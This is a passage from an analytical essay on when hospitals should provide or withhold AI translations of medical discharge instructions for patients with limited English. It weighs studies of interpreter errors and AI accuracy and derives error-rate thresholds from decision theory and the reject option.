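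*The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients*, a systematic review, cites an earlier study in which Flores and colleagues recorded 13 visits. One interpreter told a mother to put amoxicillin, an oral antibiotic, in both of her child's ears to treat an ear infection. Another said that a cream meant for a rash on the face should go on the whole body. Interpreters also left out questions about drug allergies and instructions on how much of an antibiotic to give, how often and for how long. The ad hoc interpreters included nurses, social workers and an 11-year-old sibling.

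In those 13 visits, 63% of the errors had potential clinical consequences, about three times the share for ad hoc interpreters in 2012. In another emergency department study, *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, raters considered about half the errors important. The researchers suggest that the studies had different kinds of ad hoc interpreters. They recommend that if a relative has to interpret, it should be one who doesn't live with the patient, because such relatives add less of their own to what was said.

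The 22% for ad hoc interpreters and the 92% for the Seattle hospital's Somali AI translations don't show that a relative is safer, because the first is a share of errors and the second is a share of sections. Counting errors per family brings the two closer. Flores and colleagues found 1,884 errors in 57 visits, or 33 per visit. Of these, 18%, or about six per visit, had potential consequences. The Somali AI documents averaged four flawed sections each. This comparison isn't fair either, because a visit is a long two-way conversation in which people can notice confusion and ask again.

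These studies can't establish whether the Somali parent would do better with an older child's help or with the AI's translation, because they recorded Spanish conversations in hospitals and the parent needs to understand a written English page at home. To find out, someone would have to give relatives real discharge pages, record their translations, and have the same raters score both those and the AI's.

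### Physical harm to patients with limited English

Patients with limited English also seem to suffer worse harm when something goes wrong in hospital. In *Language proficiency and adverse events in US hospitals*, Divi, Koss and colleagues (2007) collected 1,083 incident reports from six hospitals between February and August 2005, 251 about patients with limited English and 832 about English speakers. A nurse classified each report by what went wrong, why, and how badly it hurt the patient.

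| Share of incident reports | Limited English | English speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 49.1% | 29.5% |
| Severe or permanent harm, or death | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| Failure of communication | 52.4% | 35.9% |

Among the patients who were physically harmed, 46.8% of those with limited English suffered at least moderate harm, compared with 24.4% of English speakers.

These percentages describe only incidents that staff reported. Nobody counted the patients who had no incident, so the percentages can't show how often patients with limited English are injured. Staff may also hear about fewer minor problems from patients they can't talk to. If so, the incidents reported for these patients would be more serious on average, even if their care were equally safe.

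One hospital also supplied 157 of the 251 reports about patients with limited English (63%), but only 161 of the 832 about English speakers (19%). If 66% of reports at that hospital and 21% at the other five involved physical harm, regardless of the patient's language, the overall rates would still be 49% for patients with limited English and 29.5% for English speakers. Divi and colleagues accounted for this by comparing patients within each hospital when they tested for statistical significance, and the difference in harm remained significant. But the gap in the table is not adjusted for hospital, so its size could be misleading.

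Even a precise estimate of the gap wouldn't measure the harm of withholding a translated page, because the incidents happened to patients in hospital and included falls, medication errors and injuries during treatment. Better discharge instructions would have prevented few of them. The study supports the more general claim that leaving a language barrier in place is dangerous, so a hospital should not count a refusal to translate as harmless.

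### AI advice for health workers in Rwanda

Besides translating a clinician's instructions, AI can advise people who have no clinician to ask. Community health workers in Rwanda provide frontline care with limited training, often in Kinyarwanda, the national language. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could answer these workers' questions.

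After a December 2024 workshop, 101 health workers in four districts spent three weeks recording questions about typical patients and submitted 7,143. Nurses rejected 1,534 that were inaudible, lacked essential information or didn't follow the required structure. Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses then wrote answers, as a telephone advice service might, and five AI models answered the same questions.

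Six senior doctors rated the answers to a random sample of questions, 401 in English and 105 in Kinyarwanda. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 measures: agreement with medical consensus, understanding of the question, knowledge, reasoning, irrelevant content, omissions, severity of possible harm, likelihood of harm, clarity, fit with local conditions, and demographic bias.

| Who answered | Mean score in English |
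|---|---|
| Gemini-2-Flash | 4.56 |
| GPT-4o | 4.53 |
| o3-mini | 4.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.16 |
| Meditron-70B (medical) | 3.99 |
| General practitioners | About 3.7 |

The general practitioners' score is an estimate based on Gemini-2-Flash's lead over them, which averaged 0.83 points and ranged from 0.38 to 1.10 across measures. All five models scored significantly higher than the clinicians on every measure.

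In Kinyarwanda, Meditron-70B's answers were unusable. The other four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower than in English, but still significantly higher than the clinicians. Rutunda and colleagues include DeepSeek R1 among the four but write elsewhere that it couldn't work directly in Kinyarwanda, so the result is more trustworthy for the other three.

A drop of 0.15 is less than a fifth of Gemini-2-Flash's lead over the general practitioners. A health ministry that withheld the AI because it did worse in Kinyarwanda than in English would have denied its health workers advice that senior doctors rated higher than a local doctor's. All five models date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better.

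The models' lead may be smaller in practice, because the raters seemed to prefer long, structured answers and the clinicians wrote briefly. General practitioners averaged 3.38 on omissions but 4.02 on avoiding irrelevant content. A health worker phoning a doctor could ask about anything a brief answer left out.

The questions were also cleaner than those a working service would receive. The health workers had trained to describe each case completely, nurses had removed a fifth of the questions, and linguists had corrected the automatic transcripts before the models received them. A system that transcribed a child's weight incorrectly could calculate the wrong dose even if its medical knowledge was sound.

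More importantly, nobody acted on the answers, so the study can't show whether patients would recover faster or die less often. Health workers might ignore good advice or misapply it. Each test was a single question and answer, so the study also can't show whether a model would ask for a missing fact or stay consistent over ten messages. A few dangerous answers among many excellent ones could still produce an average of 4.5. Rutunda and colleagues call for field studies that measure health outcomes and say such work is under way.

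The comparison with clinicians may even have held the AI to too high a standard. The telephone advice service was imaginary, so the health workers' real alternative was often their own judgment. Their recordings included what they thought was wrong and what they had done about it. Rating those decisions alongside the AI's answers would have come closer to measuring what health workers lose without the AI.

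An AI answer cost $0.0035 on average in English and $0.0044 in Kinyarwanda, which needs about 30% more tokens for the same content. The researchers paid nurses $3.80 and general practitioners $5.43 per answer, though they think these rates were higher than normal.

Checking the answers would cost far more than producing them. The researchers paid raters $9.17 per assessment. They calculate that even at a tenth of that rate, checking the answer to one question per working day from each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year. Generating those answers would cost about $63,000, at $0.0044 each. So a health service could afford AI advice in Kinyarwanda but not human review of every answer.

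### What people do after a refusal

A parent who gets only the English page can still photograph it and translate it with a free app. Most of the Spanish-speaking caregivers in the patient portal study already used online translation. The family may then make the same mistakes they would have made with the hospital's AI, but nobody at the hospital will know which translation they used.

The free tool may also be worse than the one the hospital rejected. Rutunda and colleagues first translated the health workers' questions from Kinyarwanda into English with a specialized local tool, then switched to GPT-4o. Linguists left 21% of the local tool's translations unchanged, compared with 96% of GPT-4o's. If refusing a good system pushes people toward a bad one, they will see more errors.

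Others will ask a child, guess from the English words they know, or wait. They may return to the emergency department, which is expensive but gives someone a chance to correct a mistake.

The expected loss from a refusal is the average loss across these responses. The example below uses invented numbers for 100 Somali-speaking families who don't get the hospital's AI translation.

| What the family does | Families | Chance of a serious mistake | Expected mistakes |
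|---|---|---|---|
| Goes through the page with a professional interpreter | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| Uses a free app | 40 | 30% | 12 |
| Asks a relative | 25 | 20% | 5 |
| Guesses from the English | 15 | 40% | 6 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **24** |

Suppose 100 families would make 28 serious mistakes with the hospital's AI translation and 24 without it. Withholding the translation then prevents four mistakes. But the figure of 24 assumes that 20 of the families can use an interpreter and make only one mistake among them. If no interpreter is available at night and those 20 families have to guess, they make eight mistakes. The total without the translation rises to 31, which is three more than with it.

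The translation is equally bad in both cases, and only what families would otherwise rely on differs. A hospital that knows its AI's exact error rate but doesn't know what families do without the AI can't tell which case it is in. It could find out by asking families in follow-up calls how they read their instructions and who helped them. Staff should also record the time of discharge, because an average over day and night could hide the hours when a refusal does the most harm.

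### Who loses most when a language goes unserved

AI tends to work best in the languages whose speakers need it least. Martos and colleagues point out that Spanish speakers in the US already have more interpreters and more translated leaflets, websites and prescriptions than speakers of less common languages. If a hospital offers AI translation only in languages where it is accurate, Spanish speakers get another source of help while Somali speakers still have almost none.

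Hospitals can't easily fill that gap with people, because no hospital can keep staff on hand for every language its patients might speak. Californians speak more than 200 languages and dialects, and 6.4 million of them speak English less than very well, according to *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (2026), a report by the California health foundation CHCF.

A refusal does more harm to people who read poorly. Austad and colleagues found that the typical discharge page required an eighth- or ninth-grade reading level, and none of the 200 pages was at a fourth-grade level or below. A parent with good schooling and some English might work out the main points of such a page, but one who reads with difficulty could miss all of them. A written Somali translation would not help a parent who can't read Somali either, so that parent needs someone or something to read the instructions aloud.

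Low income and distance from a clinic probably also increase the harm when an AI refuses to help. A parent with a car, paid leave and a clinic nearby can go back and ask what the page means, but another parent may live three hours away and lose a day's wages by returning. The same refusal harms the second parent much more, so an average over all Somali speakers would understate the harm to the poorest and most remote families.

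People can also lose help they had come to rely on, as happened when the US National Weather Service paused its translations in 2025.

Leaving a language out may also make it harder to add later. If nobody uses a system in Somali, its developer collects no examples of its mistakes, has no Somali-speaking customers to satisfy, and has little reason to pay for better data. The evidence for this cycle is only indirect, such as the lack of extra training for Somali in Seattle. Another barrier is that hospitals have fewer professionally translated documents in less common languages. For this point, Martos and colleagues cite *Artificial intelligence for language translation: the equity is in the details*, a 2024 JAMA essay by three of them (Lion, Lin and Kim).

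Releasing poor AI translations would not break the cycle on its own, because developers learn very little from flawed Somali pages until a Somali reader corrects them. Martos and colleagues want vendors to allow local training in every language and hospitals to share their translated documents, with fair pay for the translators who wrote them. A hospital could train the AI locally and share its documents while still withholding the AI's translations from patients.

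### When bad help becomes the standard

Equity is also a reason to withhold AI. Kokorelias and colleagues warn that if hospitals adopt AI translation by default, the risk of error may fall disproportionately on patients who already struggle to get care. In Seattle, replacing professional translators with AI would have barely changed the number of sections with clinically impactful errors in Spanish, but would have increased it about sevenfold in Somali.

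That objection is strong when AI replaces a professional, but much weaker when the family would otherwise get only English. But a tool introduced to fill gaps can end up replacing people. Once a hospital has a translation that costs less than a cent, a manager under pressure to save money may stop paying for the much more expensive professional one. Somali speakers would then have a permanently worse service, and the hospital could still claim to serve them in their own language.

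A hospital can track how much interpreter time and how many professional translations each Somali-speaking patient receives. If these fall after the hospital introduces AI, the AI has probably replaced better help.

Forbidding a poor substitute can also push institutions to provide something better. Norway requires health workers to use professional interpreters when there is a language barrier, and bans the use of children as interpreters in dealings with the authorities. In the Nordic cancer survey, nurses in Sweden and Finland used children as interpreters more often than nurses in the other Nordic countries, and the researchers suggest that different laws may explain this. The evidence is weak because the countries differ in other ways, but it is plausible that hospitals have less reason to hire an interpreter if they can always fall back on a child or a bad translation.

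A ban on AI can push institutions to hire interpreters only where there are interpreters to hire. It might lead a Seattle hospital to pay for Somali interpreters at night. But speakers of a language with almost no qualified interpreters would lose AI help and get little or nothing in return.

Bad translations could also make patients trust a hospital less. A family that has received one page of nonsense may ignore the next, even if a professional translated it. Kokorelias and colleagues worry that AI interpreting that misses patients' emotions could discourage families from coming back or lead them to rely on their children. They argue this but haven't measured it. They report that clinicians worry about errors, while patients often find even imperfect AI interpreting reassuring. Patients who feel reassured can still misunderstand what dose to take.

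Martos and colleagues caution against assuming how families weigh quality against speed. Some parents would rather have a flawed translation tonight than a good one on Thursday, and others would rather wait. Hospitals should ask Somali-speaking families which they prefer before deciding, and tell them how often the translations contain errors so they can give an informed answer.

Faulty translations can also damage a language's written record online. According to MIT Technology Review (2025), volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and found that more than two-thirds of pages longer than several sentences contained some machine-translated text. Wikipedia is sometimes the largest source of online text in a language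 with few speakers, so AI developers may train new models on the errors of old ones. Machine-translated articles also inflate the page counts that researchers use to judge how well resourced a language is.

Wikimedia's language committee agreed to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia because its quality was so poor. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but according to Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and machine translation had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. Eurac Research's *Greenland* adds that much of the text came from people who used machine translation and didn't speak Greenlandic.

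The committee's first reason was the lack of a working community, so machine translation filled an empty encyclopedia with text that almost nobody there could check, rather than ruining a healthy one. Hospitals could do the same on a smaller scale if they published unchecked Somali leaflets on their websites. But a page that a nurse prints for one parent adds nothing to the web, so the risk to the language is a reason to keep unchecked translations offline, not to refuse to translate for the parent.

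## Setting the threshold for serving or abstaining

A hospital can set a limit on the AI's error rate by weighing the harm of serving against the harm of withholding. Below that limit, providing the translation does more good on average than refusing. In the Seattle study, the AI's Somali pages fail under almost any reasonable values for these harms, while its Spanish pages pass or fail depending on how bad a serious error is. The harder questions are who should choose those values and whether the limit should be looser for a language with fewer alternatives.

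### Deriving the limit

Suppose the nurse has an AI translation of the discharge page and nobody to check it. The decision depends on four numbers:

- *p*, the chance that the page contains a serious error
- *B*, the value to the family of a correct page
- *H*, the harm done by a page with a serious error
- *A*, the value of what the family gets after a refusal, such as an interpreter, a free app or the English page

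*B*, *H* and *A* need the same unit and the same zero point. Zero could be the outcome for a family that gets no usable instructions and comes to no harm. *A* is then negative if families without a translation tend to make dangerous guesses.

Handing over the page is worth *B* with probability 1 − *p* and −*H* with probability *p*. Refusing is worth *A*. Serving is therefore better when

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pH* > *A*

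which rearranges to

*p* < (*B* − *A*) / (*B* + *H*)

The numerator is how much better a correct page is than a refusal, and the denominator is how much better it is than a harmful page. Only the ratios matter, so a hospital can set *B* to 1 and express the other two values as multiples of it.

If an interpreter is already on the phone, even an excellent AI translation would add almost nothing, so *A* is about as large as *B* and the limit falls to roughly zero. If a refusal would leave the family as badly off as a serious error would, *A* equals −*H* and the limit is 100%.

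*H* is an average over all pages with a serious error, including those that never injure anyone. Suppose one flawed page in five leads to a mistake that harms the family ten times as much as a correct page helps them. The other four do no damage, and their correct parts help the family half as much as a correct page would. *H* is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6, and with *A* at zero the limit is 1/2.6, or 38%. Flawed Somali pages in Seattle had about four bad sections each, and flawed Spanish pages had little more than one, so *H* should be higher for Somali.

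Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic model, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + benefit/harm). The benefit is how much treatment helps someone who has the disease, and the harm is how much it hurts someone who doesn't. For a translation, the probability of disease becomes the probability that the page is right, the benefit becomes *B* − *A*, and the harm becomes *H* + *A*, which gives the same limit on *p*.

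### The reject option

Since at least 1970, machine learning researchers have studied the "reject option", which lets a model abstain when it is likely to be wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. The input may be ambiguous, like the word "discharge" in a sentence that doesn't show which sense the doctor meant. Or it may be unlike anything in the training data, as a page in a rare Somali dialect might be.

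The standard method assigns a cost to each outcome: *C*c for a correct answer, *C*r for a rejection and *C*e for an error. The model should answer when its chance of error is below (*C*r − *C*c) / (*C*e − *C*c). Researchers call this Chow's rule, after the 1970 paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. A benefit is a negative cost, so replacing the three costs with −*B*, −*A* and *H* gives the limit for the discharge page.

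Researchers often assign a penalty of 0 to a correct answer and 1 to an error, which makes the highest acceptable probability of error equal to the penalty for abstaining. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that this penalty should be below 0.5 when there are two possible answers, because otherwise random guessing would be at least as good as abstaining. This ceiling doesn't apply to translation, because a random page of Somali would almost never be right. The highest acceptable probability of error can therefore exceed 50% if a refusal is harmful enough.

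They also point out that researchers usually treat the cost of rejection as constant, although it can vary. For the hospital, it depends on the time of day, since a refusal at noon may lead to an interpreter, while one at two in the morning may lead to a free app.

No hospital knows its error probabilities exactly, but it can still use Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that the rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold a probability is on. If the penalty is 0.2 for abstaining and 1 for an error, the model should answer whenever it has more than an 80% chance of being right, whether that chance is 88% or 96%. Similarly, a hospital with a 50% limit doesn't need to know whether 90% or 97% of its Somali pages are flawed.

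### Applying the limit in Seattle

The table applies three sets of values to the AI translations that Martos and colleagues tested. The percentage under each language is the share of documents with at least one clinically impactful error. *B* is 1 throughout.

| *H* | *A* | Limit | Spanish (24%) | Vietnamese (82%) | Chinese (88%) | Somali (97%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | Serve | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |
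| 4 | 0 | 20% | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | Serve | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |

These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured *B*, *H* or *A* for discharge pages. The error rates come from one older system, so a hospital should not use them to accept or reject a current model.

The hospital can also calculate how harmful a serious error would have to be before it should abstain. If *A* is zero, the harm would have to exceed 3.25 times the value of a correct page for Spanish, 0.21 times for Vietnamese, 0.13 times for Chinese and 0.03 times for Somali. People could reasonably disagree about whether a serious error in Spanish is that harmful. But hardly anyone would put the harm as low as the Somali figure, about a thirtieth of the value of a correct page, so the hospital can reject this system's Somali pages without agreeing on an exact value for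 *H*, unless refusing would do great harm.

Professional translations are a useful check on the values. A 20% limit would rule them out in every language but Spanish, because 32% (Somali) to 59% (Chinese) of the professionals' documents in the other languages had a clinically impactful error. A hospital that is content to issue these documents must think *H* is below 4, perhaps because the raters counted errors that would only delay care. With *A* at zero, accepting the professional Chinese translations implies an *H* of less than 0.7. Even at 0.7, the limit is 59%, and the AI's error rate still exceeds it in Vietnamese, Chinese and Somali.

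The small sample matters only in Spanish, where the true rate could be from about 12% to 40%. That range includes both the 20% and the 30% limits, so reading more pages could change the decision. But the uncertainty is not a reason to refuse in the meantime. The value of serving falls linearly as *p* rises, so only the average of the plausible rates matters for a single decision. A hospital that uses the worst plausible rate "to be safe" ignores the harm of refusing.

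Even if a machine translation passes the limit, the US rules in force in July 2026 require a qualified translator to review it when accuracy is essential, the language is technical, or the text is critical to the patient's access to care (eCFR, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*). Most discharge pages meet at least one of these conditions.

### Directions, doses and first aid

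A translator can be good enough for one message and too dangerous for another. The values below are again invented, and *B* is 1 in each row, so each message has its own unit.

| Message | *H* | *A* | Limit | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions to a clinic | 0.5 | 0.2 | 53% | A wrong turn costs time, and the parent can show someone the English address |
| A medicine dose | 10 | 0.3 | 6% | An overdose can injure a child, and the parent may be able to phone a pharmacist |
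| First aid before an ambulance arrives | 1 | −0.8 | 90% | Doing nothing may be almost as bad as doing the wrong thing |

The first aid limit is high, even though the stakes are higher than for the other two messages, because giving no instruction would be terrible. If a parent needs to press on a child's bleeding wound, a garbled instruction may leave the child about as badly off as no instruction. Other first aid, such as moving someone with an injured spine, can do much more harm when done wrong. Raising *H* to 5 for those cases lowers the limit from 90% to 30%.

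US guidance makes a similar allowance. In its letter *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), the civil rights office of the US health department gives the example of an emergency medical technician who must treat someone urgently and has no other language help. In that case, it may be reasonable to use machine translation while someone finds a qualified interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the translation as soon as practicable.

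The error rate also has to come from text about as long as the message. The Seattle rates are for whole documents, which are more likely to contain an error than a single sentence about a dose.

A discharge page usually includes both a dose and directions to the clinic, and a single limit strict enough for the dose would also block the directions. The nurse could print the AI's directions and leave the dose to an interpreter. A ten-minute call may be long enough to cover the dose and the warning signs, even if it is too short for the whole page.

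### Waiting and checking

A refusal can lead someone to wait for a human translation, so *A* has to account for that option. The value of waiting is the value of the human translation minus the loss caused by the delay. If a family could either wait or go without a translation, *A* is the higher of the two values.

Suppose that human help is worth 0.95 and *H* is 1. If an interpreter is free in 20 minutes and the delay reduces that value by 0.05, *A* is 0.9 and the limit is 5%. If the only option is a written translation on Thursday and the delay reduces the value by 0.7, *A* is 0.25 and the limit is 38%. If no human help is available and the family gets nothing useful, *A* is 0 and the limit is 50%. An AI that gets 24% of pages wrong should stay switched off in the first case and be used in the other two.

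The nurse can also hand over the AI's page tonight and replace it on Thursday. This works for errors that someone can still correct by then, such as a wrong date for removing stitches, but it would not prevent an overdose tonight. When the page gives a dose, even a small chance of reaching an interpreter soon may be worth more than the AI's immediate answer.

A third option is to check the page before deciding. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds for doctors who can order a test before they treat. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats without testing if it is above the upper one, and tests if it is between them.

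Suppose a Somali speaker can spot every serious error in a translation at a cost of *k* in time and money, and the hospital then withholds the flawed pages. Checking is better than serving the translation unchecked when *p* is above *k*/(*A* + *H*), and better than refusing when *p* is below 1 − *k*/(*B* − *A*). With *B* = 1, *H* = 1, *A* = 0 and *k* = 0.1, the hospital should check whenever *p* is between 10% and 90%.

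On those numbers, the hospital should have someone check the Spanish, Vietnamese and Chinese pages from Seattle. It should reject the Somali pages without checking them, because only three in a hundred would pass and the reader's time would be better spent translating. If *H* is 4, checking is worthwhile once more than 2.5% of pages are flawed. So a hospital with a cheap and reliable checker should rarely hand over unchecked medical instructions, even if they fall within the simple limit.

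### The same accuracy for every language

Some people would reject a threshold that depends on the alternatives available to a family, and could instead require the same accuracy for every language. A hospital could then use AI for Somali only if the AI worked as well as it does for the best-served language group. This rule is simple, and it prevents a hospital from giving Somali families a translation it would consider unacceptable for anyone else.

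No translator could meet this standard if it were taken literally. If the bar is the AI's Spanish pages, 24% of which were flawed, the professional translations into Somali, Vietnamese and Chinese all fail. A hospital could instead require the AI to match professionals in the same language, but that rule would still not cover a night when no professional is available.

Developers can also equalise accuracy by making the better service worse. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down". They argue that most measures of fairness in machine learning consider only the gap between groups, so a developer can satisfy them by reducing accuracy for the group that does best. In medicine, this harms people in that group without necessarily helping anyone else. Similarly, switching off a good Spanish translator because the Somali one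 is bad would close the gap without helping Somali parents.

Refusing only the Somali pages is also unequal, even if every page the system still translates meets the same standard. Accuracy figures for translated pages alone would not show this inequality, so a hospital should publish the share of pages it translates in each language alongside their accuracy.

A hospital also cannot count on equal accuracy if it has the AI abstain on the pages it is least sure of. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of abstention on five sets of photos, X-rays and text, comparing groups for which the model was more or less accurate in each set. In one task, the model judged whether one sentence follows from another. When it abstained on the half of the examples it was least confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75%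 for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. On photos of faces, the worst-served group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more, because the model was often confident when it was wrong about that group.

The groups in those tests weren't languages and the models are old, so the numbers don't carry over to Somali. The same mechanism could still apply, since it only requires a model to be confidently wrong more often for one group. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, so those groups also get more of the refusals. When Jones and colleagues first trained models to be about equally accurate across groups, abstention improved accuracy for every group.

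The best defense of requiring equal accuracy across languages is that when a hospital serves Somali families poorly, a strict rule makes that failure visible and expensive. Losing some AI help now may be worth it if that forces the hospital to hire interpreters.

This reply works only if the pressure leads to an improvement. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to levelling down when one group's loss does not help another. By the same reasoning, a hospital that refuses AI in Somali on grounds of equality should be able to say which interpreter it is hiring instead and when they start.

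US law has also become less helpful to anyone who wants equal results. According to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), the health department's 2026 final rule eliminates disparate impact under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers federally funded programs. Disparate impact means judging a practice by its unequal effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. As of July 2026, the separate regulation on meaningful access requires "reasonable steps" and accurate, timely language help, but it doesn't require equal accuracy across languages.

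### Better than the alternative

The other standard is to serve whenever the AI is better than what the person would otherwise have. This is the decision rule with a realistic value for *A*. Raters scored AI advice for Rwandan health workers slightly lower in Kinyarwanda than in English, so requiring equal accuracy would forbid it. This standard would allow it because it still scored higher than local clinicians' advice.

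With *B* and *H* both at 1, the Seattle system's Somali pages would pass only if *A* were below −0.94, meaning that a refusal would harm families nearly as much as a serious error. A hospital can't assume that a refusal is this harmful just because a family has no interpreter.

The strongest objection is that the hospital partly controls *A*. Suppose a night interpreter gives families help worth 0.8. With *H* at 1, the AI's error limit is 10%, so a system that gets 24% of pages wrong fails. The hospital then cuts the interpreter to save money. *A* drops to 0, the limit rises to 50%, and the same system passes. The value of the help families get falls from 0.8 to 0.52, yet at each step the hospital can show that it gave them something better than the alternative.

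Defenders of the standard can answer that the hospital was wrong to cut the interpreter, but that a parent at two in the morning still needs the best help available. Refusing to help would punish the family for the hospital's decision. They can add that a looser limit for Somali doesn't mean Somali children matter less, because *B* and *H* are the same for every child and only *A* differs.

Both sides have a point because they are answering different questions. The nurse is deciding what to do tonight and should compare the AI with the help that is available, while the manager is setting next year's budget and should compare it with the help the hospital could reasonably provide. If the manager also treats tonight's lack of interpreters as fixed, the hospital can justify almost any decline in service.

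*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) offers a stricter comparison. Its test requires that a group with its own model do at least as well with it as with a single model shared by everyone, and at least as well as with any other group's model. A hospital would fail the second requirement if its manager paid for a strong model in Spanish and used a cheap one in Somali, when the strong one would have worked better in both languages. It would fail even if the cheap model were better than no translation at all.

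Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equal performance, so that developers improve the worst results without lowering the best. A hospital could decide, for example, that no more than 30% of the documents translated into any language may have a clinically impactful error. But if it refuses to translate into languages that miss the minimum, their speakers again get no translation. The minimum protects them only if the hospital must then find them an interpreter or a better system.

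### Who should set the values

No single group knows enough to set all three values. Clinicians know what happens to a child who gets twice the dose. Families know what they do with an English page at midnight, how hard a night of worry is on them, and whether a neighbor can help. Interpreters know how long people actually wait. Martos and colleagues call for patients and families to have a say at every stage of introducing AI.

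A hospital shouldn't set the values alone, because it has incentives to err in both directions. It may be sued over a bad translation it issued, but probably not over a mistake a parent made with a free app after the hospital's system refused to translate. This encourages it to exaggerate *H* and overlook the harm in *A*. The low price of AI encourages it to do the opposite. An AI vendor has an even clearer interest in a limit that lets the system translate more often.

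Few parents could say what *H* should be, but they could say how many families would have to receive a correct page to make up for one that receives a page with a serious error. If they say four, *H* is 4 and, with *A* at zero, the limit is 20%. An answer of one gives a limit of 50%, and nineteen gives 5%. A hospital could ask Somali-speaking parents for this number, showing them real examples of serious errors, before anyone has seen the test results.

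People who can't agree on the costs of errors and refusals can still agree on a limit for one of them. Hendrickx and colleagues describe systems that answer as many requests as possible within a maximum error rate, and others that minimize errors within a maximum refusal rate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the costs are usually unknown in practice, and describes a method that limits the refusal rate for each class separately. A hospital could similarly cap refusals in each language. If the AI reached the cap in Somali, the hospital would have to add interpreters before the AI could refuse any more Somali speakers.

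### Whether a user may choose risky help

A parent may prefer a flawed translation to none, and there is a good case for respecting that preference, because the parent knows more than the hospital about what help is available at home. People also weigh the same harm differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for this in the medical model by multiplying the harm of treatment by the weight a particular patient gives it. A patient who minds side effects twice as much therefore needs twice the probability of disease before accepting treatment.

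For the Seattle system's Spanish pages, with *A* at zero, a parent who considers a serious error twice as bad as a correct page is good would tolerate an error rate of up to 33% and accept the page, while one who considers it five times as bad would tolerate only 17% and decline. Both choices are reasonable, so a hospital that imposes one answer will be wrong for some families. A parent who accepts a Somali page despite the 97% error rate has probably misunderstood the risk or faces a worse alternative, and the nurse should find out which before printing the page.

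Consent cannot justify every risk. The parent is accepting a risk on behalf of a child, and doctors already refuse some things that parents ask for. Consent also means little if the hospital created the shortage of interpreters that makes a bad translation attractive. If a family is willing to take the AI's page, the hospital should offer it as an additional option, never in place of an interpreter it would otherwise have provided.

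US rules let patients decline language help altogether, according to eCFR. Patients can also ask for an adult companion to interpret, but only if they make the request in private, with a qualified interpreter present and the companion out of the room. The companion must agree, staff must document it, and relying on that person must be appropriate. The rules have no similar exception that lets a patient waive human review of a machine translation.

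IHI's *Patient Safety AI Considerations for Patients* (2024), from a health care quality nonprofit, recommends that health systems tell patients about their use of generative AI, let patients opt out, and have an alternative ready. Without an alternative, a Somali-speaking parent who opts out gets the English page, which is the same as being refused help.

### When the warning has to be translated

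To make an informed choice, the parent needs the risk explained in Somali. If the hospital translates that warning with the same AI, it may be wrong too. A warning is easier to translate than surgical instructions, but a parent who can't read English can't tell whether the translation is correct.

The hospital can avoid this by paying a professional to translate one fixed warning and having a second person check it. Every family gets the same words, so the cost per family is tiny. A recording would also reach parents who can't read Somali.

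A parent needs to know from the warning roughly how many pages in a hundred have a serious error, which parts are most dangerous to get wrong, and what other help is available and when. When a machine translation doesn't need human review, the HHS Office for Civil Rights wants patients to be warned that it may contain errors, but the same warning would fit a system that fails on 2% of pages and one that fails on 97%.

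The parent also needs a way to deal with a suspicious sentence. Xiao and colleagues found that people who didn't know the source language often relied on a flawed translation because they couldn't assess it, not because they assumed it was correct, so telling them to be careful adds little. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025) similarly describes a warning as a first signal, after which users have to know how to recover from an error. The Somali parent could be given a phone number for an interpreter, with the English page attached for the interpreter to read from.

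People may not understand even a perfect warning. In the London study of cancer booklets, only about 15% of people understood the aim of treatment from a professional translation. A hospital should therefore ask parents to explain the risk back in their own words before treating their consent as informed.

That conversation normally requires an interpreter, and an interpreter who is on the phone could translate the dose instead. The hospital should therefore discuss the risk earlier, when interpreters are available, such as at registration or during a daytime visit. Staff can record whether the parent would want an AI translation if no interpreter could be reached at night, and for which kinds of instructions. The parent should be able to change that answer at any time, and staff should ask again when the hospital replaces the system.

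## Catching unreliable answers one at a time

A hospital that wants to withhold only the unreliable Somali pages needs a signal that separates good pages from bad ones. *HealMed* found that current models almost never decline on their own, so someone has to add a separate check. Outside the best-resourced languages, signals from the model itself, such as its stated confidence, have often done little better than chance. Translating the page back into English has exposed more of the dangerous errors, but the main experiment used Chinese, a well-resourced language.

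### What a system can check

| Signal | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model gives a number for how likely its answer is to be right | It may give the same number every time |
| Agreement | The model answers several times, and the system measures how much the answers differ | The model can repeat the same mistake |
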